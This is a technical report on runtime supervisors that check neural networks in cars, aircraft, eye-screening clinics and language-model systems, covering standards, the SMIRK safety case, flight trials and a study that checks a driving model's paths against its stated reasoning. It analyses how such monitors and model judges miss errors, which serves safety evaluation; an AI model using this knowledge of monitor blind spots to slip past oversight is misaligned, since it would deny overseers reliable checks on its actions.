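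A more practical reply is to assess each known out-of-scope condition separately. Fog is outside the scope of many systems, but engineers can photograph it, so they can measure how often a supervisor rejects foggy images. If fog accounted for 20% of the out-of-scope cases in the stop-sign example, and tests showed that a learned supervisor caught at least 90% of those, it would add 18 percentage points to the 49.5% from the location check. The evaluator would give the supervisor no credit for conditions that nobody had listed. This is consistent with the reasoning of Kläs and colleagues, whose objection concerns inputs that nobody can sample. However, the test images must represent the fog that the car will meet, and images of simulated fog may not.

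### What current rules require

European aviation has the most specific provisions. EASA's guidance covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems, which assist people or work with them as a team. According to Valentin and colleagues, it names three things to monitor in operation: the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. They add that engineers have made substantial progress on the first two, but the third remains a gap. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) summarises certification guidance and lists mandatory supervision of environmental conditions and a check that these conditions match the training data distribution. The supervision corresponds to an operational design domain (ODD) supervisor and the check to an OOD supervisor.

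EASA is now turning this guidance into regulation. Its plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, uses the second issue of the guidance as its basis. The first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the agency was still moving toward such requirements in September 2026.

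For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working detector misclassifying a pedestrian. ISO issued it as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. Henriksson and colleagues describe the preliminary version as sorting all possible events into four groups, by whether they are safe or unsafe and known or unknown. Developers look for unknown unsafe scenarios, then change the design to make them safe. Although the standard has no clause requiring a supervisor, Henriksson and colleagues argue that this process should lead to such a requirement, because driving in an environment too different from the training data is a major known hazard.

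The process also includes an estimate of how likely the car is to encounter hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified. This likelihood is similar to the out-of-scope probability in the stop-sign example, and equally hard to measure. Borg and colleagues note that such standards set high-level requirements and leave each company to collect the evidence and argue that it is enough. ISO 21448 also excludes deliberate attacks, so a supervisor's results on adversarial images belong in a separate security argument.

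ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO must convert into a full standard within six years or withdraw. During its development, Kläs and colleagues noted that the standards project was considering safety cases for learned components whose failure could cause harm.

The EU AI Act affects cars and aircraft mainly through the existing rules for those products. Article 108, for example, leads to the EASA proposals described above. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include logging, human oversight and robustness, and its 2024 text mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. A supervisor with a fallback fits that description, but the Act doesn't set a detection rate for supervisors. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to changes that simplify some of the AI rules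 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### A published safety case: SMIRK

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector and supervisor in SMIRK, the simulated braking system. They combined the ISO 21448 process with AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 pieces of evidence for a machine learning component. The ODD is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on figures and objects absent from its training data.

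The supervisor makes needless braking less likely but missed pedestrians more likely:

- P(needless braking) = P(false detection) × P(supervisor accepts it)
- P(missed pedestrian) = P(detector misses) + P(detector finds the pedestrian) × P(supervisor rejects the detection)

The first line is the product of errors and misses again. The independent test measured both effects.

| | Limit | Detector alone | With supervisor |
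|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% (165) | 3.2% (2,927) |

The detector alone fails the first requirement but meets both with its supervisor, so the safety case depends on the supervisor. The supervisor removed 307 false detections within 80 metres, but it also rejected 2,762 correct ones, all of them within 50 metres, where a driver has the least time to react.

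The rejections were also very uneven across the three figures in the test images. The supervisor rejected 13 correct detections of the woman in business clothes, 203 of the child and 2,546 of the male construction worker. The training data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the supervisor may have rejected the worker because of his unfamiliar clothing. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for the child, the hardest figure to detect, and reported 0.81% missed within 50 metres. They did not report the same check for the worker. Each figure went through the same 616 scenarios, so the worker should appear in about as many close images as the child (30,731). The supervisor's rejections alone would then make up about 8.3% of those images, above the 7% limit.

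The evidence that the supervisor prevents needless braking is weaker than the number of images suggests. The supervisor rejected every false detection of a geometric shape, but the test used cubes and pyramids in only 40 simulated scenes. Even if each scene counts as an independent trial, no misses in 40 gives an upper bound of about 7% on the miss rate. The result also doesn't extend to animals or road signs, because the simulation contained only scripted objects.

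In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. With no failures to brake in 25 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 11%. The worker appeared in only four of the scenarios, so these tests could easily have missed the problem with him.

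Two design decisions limit the claim further. The autoencoder could not reliably tell shapes from people at close range, so the supervisor is switched off for objects less than 10 metres away. It also examines only the part of the image around the detected object. An earlier version used the whole image and showed promise in recognising nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not detect the shapes. The safety case can therefore include the claim that the supervisor rejects certain objects on a clear day, but it contains no evidence that the supervisor would detect the car leaving its ODD.

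## Supervisors in cars, aircraft, clinics and language models

SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and most of the other results so far come from stored images or simulated drives. There is less evidence from real vehicles and clinics, partly because operators can count alarms much more easily than misses. A log lists every output the supervisor rejected, but someone has to check the accepted outputs against the right answers to find the errors it missed.

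### A toolkit on the motorway and in a tunnel

Cheng and colleagues report that a proprietary version of their toolkit, nn-dependability-kit, helped to improve a highway driving component developed by Audi. The component was at level 3, which means that the car drives itself under set conditions and the usual fallback is the driver, who must take over when asked.

The paper reports in two sentences that the toolkit helped to understand and improve the component's quality, without naming the tools involved. Besides runtime supervision, the toolkit measures data coverage, tests networks with noisy images and searches for proofs, all before deployment. The statement is evidence that the toolkit was useful in a carmaker's development work. It doesn't show that a supervisor ran in Audi's cars, and it includes no count of alarms or misses. Audi and the supplier DENSO also supported the research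 through joint projects, so the assessment is not independent.

In one of the paper's worked examples, a network chooses which vehicle the cruise control should follow. The network receives a fixed number of slots for detected vehicles, so if the camera finds eight vehicles, slots 9 and 10 stay empty. Cheng and colleagues use a verifier to search for any input that would make the network choose an empty slot. If the search finds one, engineers could add a supervisor with a one-line rule that rejects such choices during operation. The rule would not reject the choice of a real vehicle in the wrong lane.

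*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes two later projects. One developed a system that finds pedestrians and stationary vehicles in images from surveillance cameras in road tunnels. The developers validated it in a working tunnel, where it outperformed the older system. They left out the toolkit's runtime supervisor because human operators cross-check the system.

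An operator who checks only the system's reports can dismiss a false detection but gets no report to check when the network misses a pedestrian. SMIRK's supervisor has the same limitation, since it examines an image only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. An operator who also watches the camera pictures could catch the missed pedestrians, but this would take the attention that the system was meant to save.

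A supervisor might also have been useful in the tunnel project. Under artificial noise, the network's confidence fell by 95% on average. The team trained two more robust versions, one better at handling snow and haze and the other better at handling camera faults. It chose the second because weather affects only the cameras near the entrance and exit, while camera faults can occur anywhere. That was sensible for the tunnel as a whole, but it gave the cameras at both ends the version that was less robust to weather.

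### Flight trials

Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA flight tests of safety software for uncrewed aircraft in cities. The software runs independently of the autopilot, which it treats as unassured (not shown to meet the usual safety standards). It estimates risk during the flight and, if necessary, starts a contingency manoeuvre, automatically or through the pilot. This arrangement, called run-time assurance, is the aviation version of a supervisor with a fallback. The arrangement works for any autopilot, with or without a neural network, so the tests provide more evidence about the arrangement itself than about recognising a network's errors.

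A trial by the German Aerospace Center did involve a neural network. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) considers an air taxi that uses a downward-facing camera to check whether anyone is standing on its landing pad. If the detector finds a person, the aircraft aborts the landing and can fly to another pad. The team demonstrated an aborted landing at an airfield in Cochstedt using a small uncrewed aircraft, with puppets in place of people.

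The supervisor checks whether the detector is working within its operational design domain (ODD). The team set separate limits for the aircraft and for the detector.

| Condition | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Area | The airfield | Four partly overlapping zones, depending on the phase of the mission |

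The gap between the two columns matters most in the last 20 metres of a landing, where the aircraft is within its limits but the detector is not. A supervisor that applies the altitude limit strictly has to reject the detector's output there on every landing. The detector must therefore confirm that the pad is clear while the aircraft is still above 20 metres, and another safeguard has to deal with anyone who walks onto the pad afterwards.

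The team chose the detector's limits using the available training data and engineering judgement. Limits on altitude and speed make sense, because people look smaller from higher up and speed blurs the image. But a limit based on the data the team had may be stricter or looser than the point at which the detector starts to fail.

A second group of checks measures brightness, saturation, entropy and edges in each image. Torens and colleagues remove very dark or blurred images using fixed limits that are the same for every network. They also compare these measurements with those of the training images and remove images unlike any the detector was trained on. Neither check would reveal that the detector had missed a person in a sharp, well-lit image.

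When the supervisor rejects the detector's output, a report of an empty pad can't count as clearance to land, so the cautious response is again to abort. A false alarm therefore does fairly little harm as long as the battery allows a second approach. According to Torens and colleagues, the flight results indicate that monitoring the ODD can support both performance and safety. Estimating how often the system misses people would take many more flights than a demonstration involves. Even 50 independent landings with a puppet on the pad and no misses would only show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 6%.

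### Supervised taxiing

Taxiing suits a supervisor because an aircraft moving slowly on the ground can usually stop. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, presents a supervisor for a network that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway. The network uses wing-mounted cameras to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. The supervisor typically checks a set of rules once or ten times a second. If the network breaks an important rule, a switch replaces its output with a fallback. This can be dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction, or a full stop and a call to a remote operator.

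Many of the rules concern how long a problem lasts. The controller can correct a brief bad reading, so one rule allows readings outside the normal range for up to two seconds. Another raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10° lasts for over ten seconds. At the highest permitted speed of 5 metres per second, an aircraft with a heading error of 10° moves about 8.7 metres (28 feet) sideways in ten seconds. The researchers use a deviation of 40 feet as the limit in much of their analysis. An aircraft that started on the centre line would therefore still be within the limit when the alarm came, but one that started 15 feet to that side would not.

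The limits for the rules come from simulated taxiing under varied conditions. With the 40-foot limit, the network performed satisfactorily only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Images from earlier in the morning were darker than those in training, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow was in view. Engineers can't set an ODD by common sense alone, because one that required only clear daylight would have let the network steer all afternoon.

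He and colleagues took similar care with dirt on the lens. A dark spot was harmless in many parts of the image but carried a high risk near the horizon and close to the front wheel. Their supervisor locates the spot, compares its position with a map of the risky regions and ignores it if it lies outside them, which avoids many false alarms. The map depends on how the network learned to find the centre line, so engineers would have to draw a new one after retraining.

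All of these tests ran in a flight simulator, and the paper gives neither an alarm rate nor a miss rate. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes another demonstration with a taxiing network, built at Collins Aerospace. It has several different monitors and kept the aircraft system safe despite defects in the network. According to Torens and colleagues, these monitors check for large deviations from the centre line using computer vision and position and inertial sensors. These sensors don't depend on the camera, so they can reveal an error even when the image looks normal.

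Independent measurements could also help with mistakes unrelated to image quality. Cofer (2023) reports a formal analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away when another aircraft flies in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft doesn't turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. A supervisor that looks for unfamiliar inputs might accept this case, because such a network trains on approaching aircraft. A rule about the distance between the two aircraft would not depend on whether the input is familiar.

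### Clinics

The second project Sahu and colleagues describe is a prototype that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The developers had 9,316 images with signs of the disease and 25,810 without. The supervisor compares the on/off pattern of neurons that each image produces in the network with the patterns from training. If none match, it warns the user, and the doctor relies on their own judgement instead.

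The supervisor found no match for what the paper calls "a few cases", all of which the network had classified with at least 92% confidence. A supervisor that rejected only outputs below 90% confidence would have accepted them all. The two kinds of score can therefore disagree, but this doesn't show which is better at finding errors, because a confident answer about an unusual retina may still be right. Calculating a miss rate would require counting the wrong diagnoses among the images that did have a match.

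Sahu and colleagues also report that the network's answer always agreed with the label of the training image whose pattern was closest. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the patterns come from the layer just before the output, which the network uses to compute its answer. Two images with nearly the same pattern will usually get the same answer, even when it is wrong for one of them.

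The developers' application also uses the patterns to show the doctor training images with patterns similar to the patient's, so that the doctor can compare them and accept or reject the network's answer. This gives the doctor, who acts as the fallback, a basis for judgment that a warning alone does not provide. However, if the network has missed a small lesion, the images shown as similar may be ones without lesions.

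Eye screening also uses a simpler kind of supervisor, which checks the quality of each photograph and rejects those too poor to grade. Staff then have to retake the photograph or refer the patient to a specialist. In clinics, such checks have rejected many images. The share of patients affected can be higher than the share of images rejected. If the software rejects 10% of photographs and needs one of each eye, 19% of patients will have at least one rejection, assuming that the two photographs fail independently. If a dim room spoils both photographs, the share is closer to 10%, but those patients leave without a result for either eye.

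A quality check's misses are harder to count. A miss is a poor photograph that the software accepts and then grades wrongly, for example as healthy. The clinic's records will not show the error unless a specialist also grades the accepted photographs or the patient is examined again later.

In other medical systems, the supervisor defers to a doctor when the network seems unreliable. An evaluation of such a system has to count the doctor's errors too, because the doctor sees an unusual selection of cases. Suppose a doctor would make 40 errors reading 1,000 cases alone. With the supervisor from the opening table, the network handles 875 cases and makes 20 errors, and the doctor reads the other 125. If the doctor's 40 errors were spread evenly, five would be among those 125, and the system would make 25 errors in total. But a good supervisor refers the hard cases. If 25 of the doctor's errors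 were among them, the total would be 45, which is worse than the doctor alone. The supervisor's recall would be the same in both cases.

### What a review of practice found

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications on monitoring in operation. It includes 36 items of grey literature, such as company websites, tool documentation and preprints, to cover what practitioners do as well as what researchers propose.

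| Type of publication | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in a laboratory, a simulation or an academic case study | 72 | 52.9% |
| Proposals with no evaluation beyond a small example | 32 | 23.5% |
| Industrial evaluations | 18 | 13.2% |
| Conceptual, experience and opinion papers | 14 | 10.3% |

The 13.2% figure probably overstates the share of field trials, because the category also includes surveys of practitioners. The industrial evaluations mostly concern model accuracy, gradual changes in data, and data quality. Naveed and colleagues list 21 publications on safety monitoring, none of which is among the 18 industrial evaluations, although two of the 18 claim reduced risk as a benefit.

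Company practice and safety research also have different aims. Declining accuracy motivated 28% of the grey literature but 13% of the academic work, while safety violations motivated 8% of the grey literature and 17% of the academic work. A company that monitors for declining accuracy usually wants to know when to retrain a model. It can compare this week's data with last month's and alert an engineer, without rejecting any outputs. A good tool for this may be of little help in a car, where the supervisor has to decide whether to trust the network's output for the current image.

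The review also contains little about the burden of false alarms in practice. Only one publication listed preventing alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms because there are too many, as a goal. Naveed and colleagues found no stated limitations in 56 of the 136 publications, including nearly 70% of the grey literature.

The review by Naveed and colleagues left out papers that only present a new method for detecting drift or out-of-distribution inputs, which excludes many of the scoring methods described earlier. Including those papers would probably have made the share of industrial evaluations even smaller. The review also left out language models, so its figures don't describe how companies monitor chatbots.

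### When the output is text

Like a supervisor for an image classifier, a supervisor for a language model scores each output and decides whether the user should see it. If it rejects an answer, the system may display a message that it can't answer, run a new search for information, or pass the question to a person. Evaluation is harder than for a classifier because many differently worded answers can be right. Comparing labels isn't enough, so a person or a program has to judge each answer before anyone can fill in a table of counts.

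The first choice is which outputs to count as bad. A detector of unsupported answers flags claims that are missing from the source material given to the model, whether or not those claims are false. Suppose an outdated leaflet gives the maximum dose of a drug as 10 mg, but doctors have since lowered it to 5 mg. A perfect detector of unsupported answers would accept the dangerous answer of 10 mg because the leaflet supports it, and reject the correct answer of 5 mg. Similarly, a perfect out-of-distribution detector accepts a familiar image that the network gets wrong.

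The error rate also depends on the unit of evaluation. If 10% of claims are wrong and every answer contains five claims, 41% of answers contain at least one wrong claim, assuming that the errors are independent. Precision depends on the proportion of bad outputs, so the precision of a detector that checks claims separately is not comparable with that of one that accepts or rejects whole answers.

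Next comes the choice of judge. Evaluators can search for the wording of a reference answer, ask another language model, or ask people. All three make mistakes, and the effect on a detector's score depends on which answers they misjudge. Take the simple case first, in which the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's anomaly score. Let A be the AUROC that a detector would have with perfect labels. If a share a of the answers marked wrong are really right, and a share b of those marked right are really wrong, then

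measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b)(A − ½)

With an A of 0.85, an a of 20% and a b of 10%, the measured value is 0.745. The detector looks worse than it is, but so does every other detector tested with the same labels, and their ranking stays the same.

The judge's mistakes can distort an evaluation more when they are related to the detector's score. Many simple detectors use the probabilities that the language model gave to its own words. If each word has a probability of 90%, the product is 59% for an answer of five words and 12% for one of 20 words, so the longer answer looks more suspicious. In a test with 100 short answers and 100 long ones, with 20 wrong answers in each group, a score that measures only length has an AUROC of 0.5. If the judge checks for the exact wording of a reference answer, it may mark 30 of the correct long answers as wrong because they are phrased differently, which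 would raise the AUROC of the same useless score to 0.66.

A judge can also miss the supervisor's errors if it shares the supervisor's weaknesses, as it might when both rely on the same language model. In the opening table, the supervisor accepts 20 of 100 bad outputs. If the judge also approves 15 of those 20, the evaluator counts only 85 bad outputs and five misses. Measured recall is then 94%, although true recall is 80%. To detect this, people have to label a random sample of the answers that both the supervisor and the judge approved.

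*Drive the Thoughts* shows how much model judges can differ. It used four models to decide whether each of 100 driving plans matched a short text description. People found 26 plans that did not match. Given the same evidence about each plan, the four models found 25, 28, 39 and 45. An evaluator who relied on one of these models for labels could therefore conclude that a quarter of the plans were faulty, or nearly half.

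Human labels are more trustworthy, but they are least certain for hazardous or unusual scenes, where they matter most. Two people judging whether plan and description matched agreed on all ten ordinary driving plans and on 14 of 18 plans from hazardous or unusual scenes. They agreed on only 13 of 19 when judging whether the description itself was reliable, and had to settle the differences by discussion or leave cases out.

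### Checking a driving model's plan against its reasoning

The driving plans came from Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and text as input and produces actions. At each planning step, Alpamayo writes a short statement of what it will do and why, such as slowing down for a red light, and plots a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Several paths may be safe, so *Drive the Thoughts* checks the path against the model's own statement instead of a single correct answer. The monitor raises an alarm if the path doesn't carry out the stated manoeuvre.

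This works only if the statement is sound. The researchers checked whether each of 150 statements fitted the visible scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third failed. In 43 of the 50 failures, the statement relied on something the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was in the next lane. The statements were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of giving way.

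The researchers tested their monitors only on the 100 statements that had passed this human check. This left out eight of the 17 unsafe paths among the original 150, because their statements were unreliable. If a statement proposes overtaking into oncoming traffic and the path does that, a consistency monitor raises no alarm because the two match. A working system would need another supervisor to check the statements first.

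Even when the statement is sound, comparing its words with the path's coordinates is difficult. The simplest monitor converts the statement and the path into labels from a fixed list and checks whether they match. The second monitor gives both to a model judge, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm. The third, lane-aware monitor also gives the judge the car's position relative to its lane.

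In one example, the statement said that the car would move slightly left to avoid a rubbish bin. Relative to its lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Because the road bent to the right, the path still ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading, which would look like a contradiction if the lane were ignored.

The table shows results for the 100 reliable statements. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are large language models, and Qwen3.5-4B is a small one. Jev 1.14 gives a probability for each possible score and writes no text. The delay is the median time per plan.

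| Monitor | Inconsistent plans caught (of 26) | False alarms on consistent plans (of 74) | Unsafe plans caught (of 9) | False alarms on safe plans (of 91) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Path only, Opus | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 | not timed |
| Lane-aware, Opus | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 | not timed |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen | 23 | 16 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
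| Lane-aware, Jev | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

Giving the judge lane information helped more than using a better judge. The small Qwen model had a higher F1 with lane information (0.71) than Opus had without it (0.61). Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms on bends.

Consistency between a path and its statement is only a proxy for safety. Seven of the nine unsafe paths contradicted their statements, and every lane-aware monitor caught all seven. The other two matched their statements, so even a perfect consistency monitor would miss them. It would also raise 19 false alarms on harmless paths that contradicted their statements.

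The lane-aware monitor with Opus still did better than chance. It flagged 25 of the 100 plans, including seven of the nine unsafe ones. Flagging 25 plans at random would catch two or three unsafe ones on average, and would catch seven or more less than once in 1,000 tries. The better version of SelfOracle, which looks only for unfamiliar camera images, flagged three unsafe plans and raised 16 false alarms. With only nine unsafe plans, the lane-aware monitor's true recall could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. On a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitors flagged between seven and ten, depending on the judge.

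Precision would be much lower on an ordinary journey. If one plan in 1,000 were unsafe and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the monitor with Opus would raise about 250 false alarms for each unsafe plan it caught. Both rates might be better in ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose their scenes for variety and the statements were most reliable in routine driving.

Some of these monitors are too slow to use while the car is driving. Alpamayo makes ten plans a second. A single DeepSeek judge can check about one plan in 38, and its verdict arrives after the car has covered more than half of the 6.4-second path. Qwen's verdict arrives long after the path has ended. Jev nearly keeps pace, but it raised false alarms on 42% of the safe plans. Opus had the fewest false alarms of the judges, but it ran through a service that doesn't record the time for each plan. The study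 therefore doesn't identify a monitor that is fast enough to check every plan and also raises few false alarms. Checking every plan may be unnecessary, since successive plans overlap.

The right threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. If only a score of 1 raises an alarm, 77% to 88% of the lane-aware monitors' alarms are correct, but they catch only 27% to 42% of the inconsistent plans. *Drive the Thoughts* suggests this setting for a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre. If every score up to 4 raises an alarm, the judges catch at least 88% of inconsistent plans, but most alarms are false. This is acceptable only if a false alarm does little harm, for example when the plan is just saved for later review.

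Waiting for a second alarm has a similar effect. On 92 of the plans, requiring Qwen to flag two plans in a row raised precision from 58% to 88% and lowered recall from 88% to 60%. Some of the lost alarms may have been unnecessary, because a model that replans every tenth of a second may correct a bad plan before the car has followed much of it.

A system that plans in words can also fall back on another plan, which an image classifier cannot do. *Drive the Thoughts* cites work in which a robot arm generates several possible actions, simulates the outcome of each and carries out one that fits its stated plan. Nobody has yet tried this with the driving monitors. The researchers checked only recorded plans, so they could not measure whether acting on the alarms would have made the drive safer. NVIDIA has meanwhile released Alpamayo 2 Super, a successor to the model they studied, and its statements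 and mistakes may differ.
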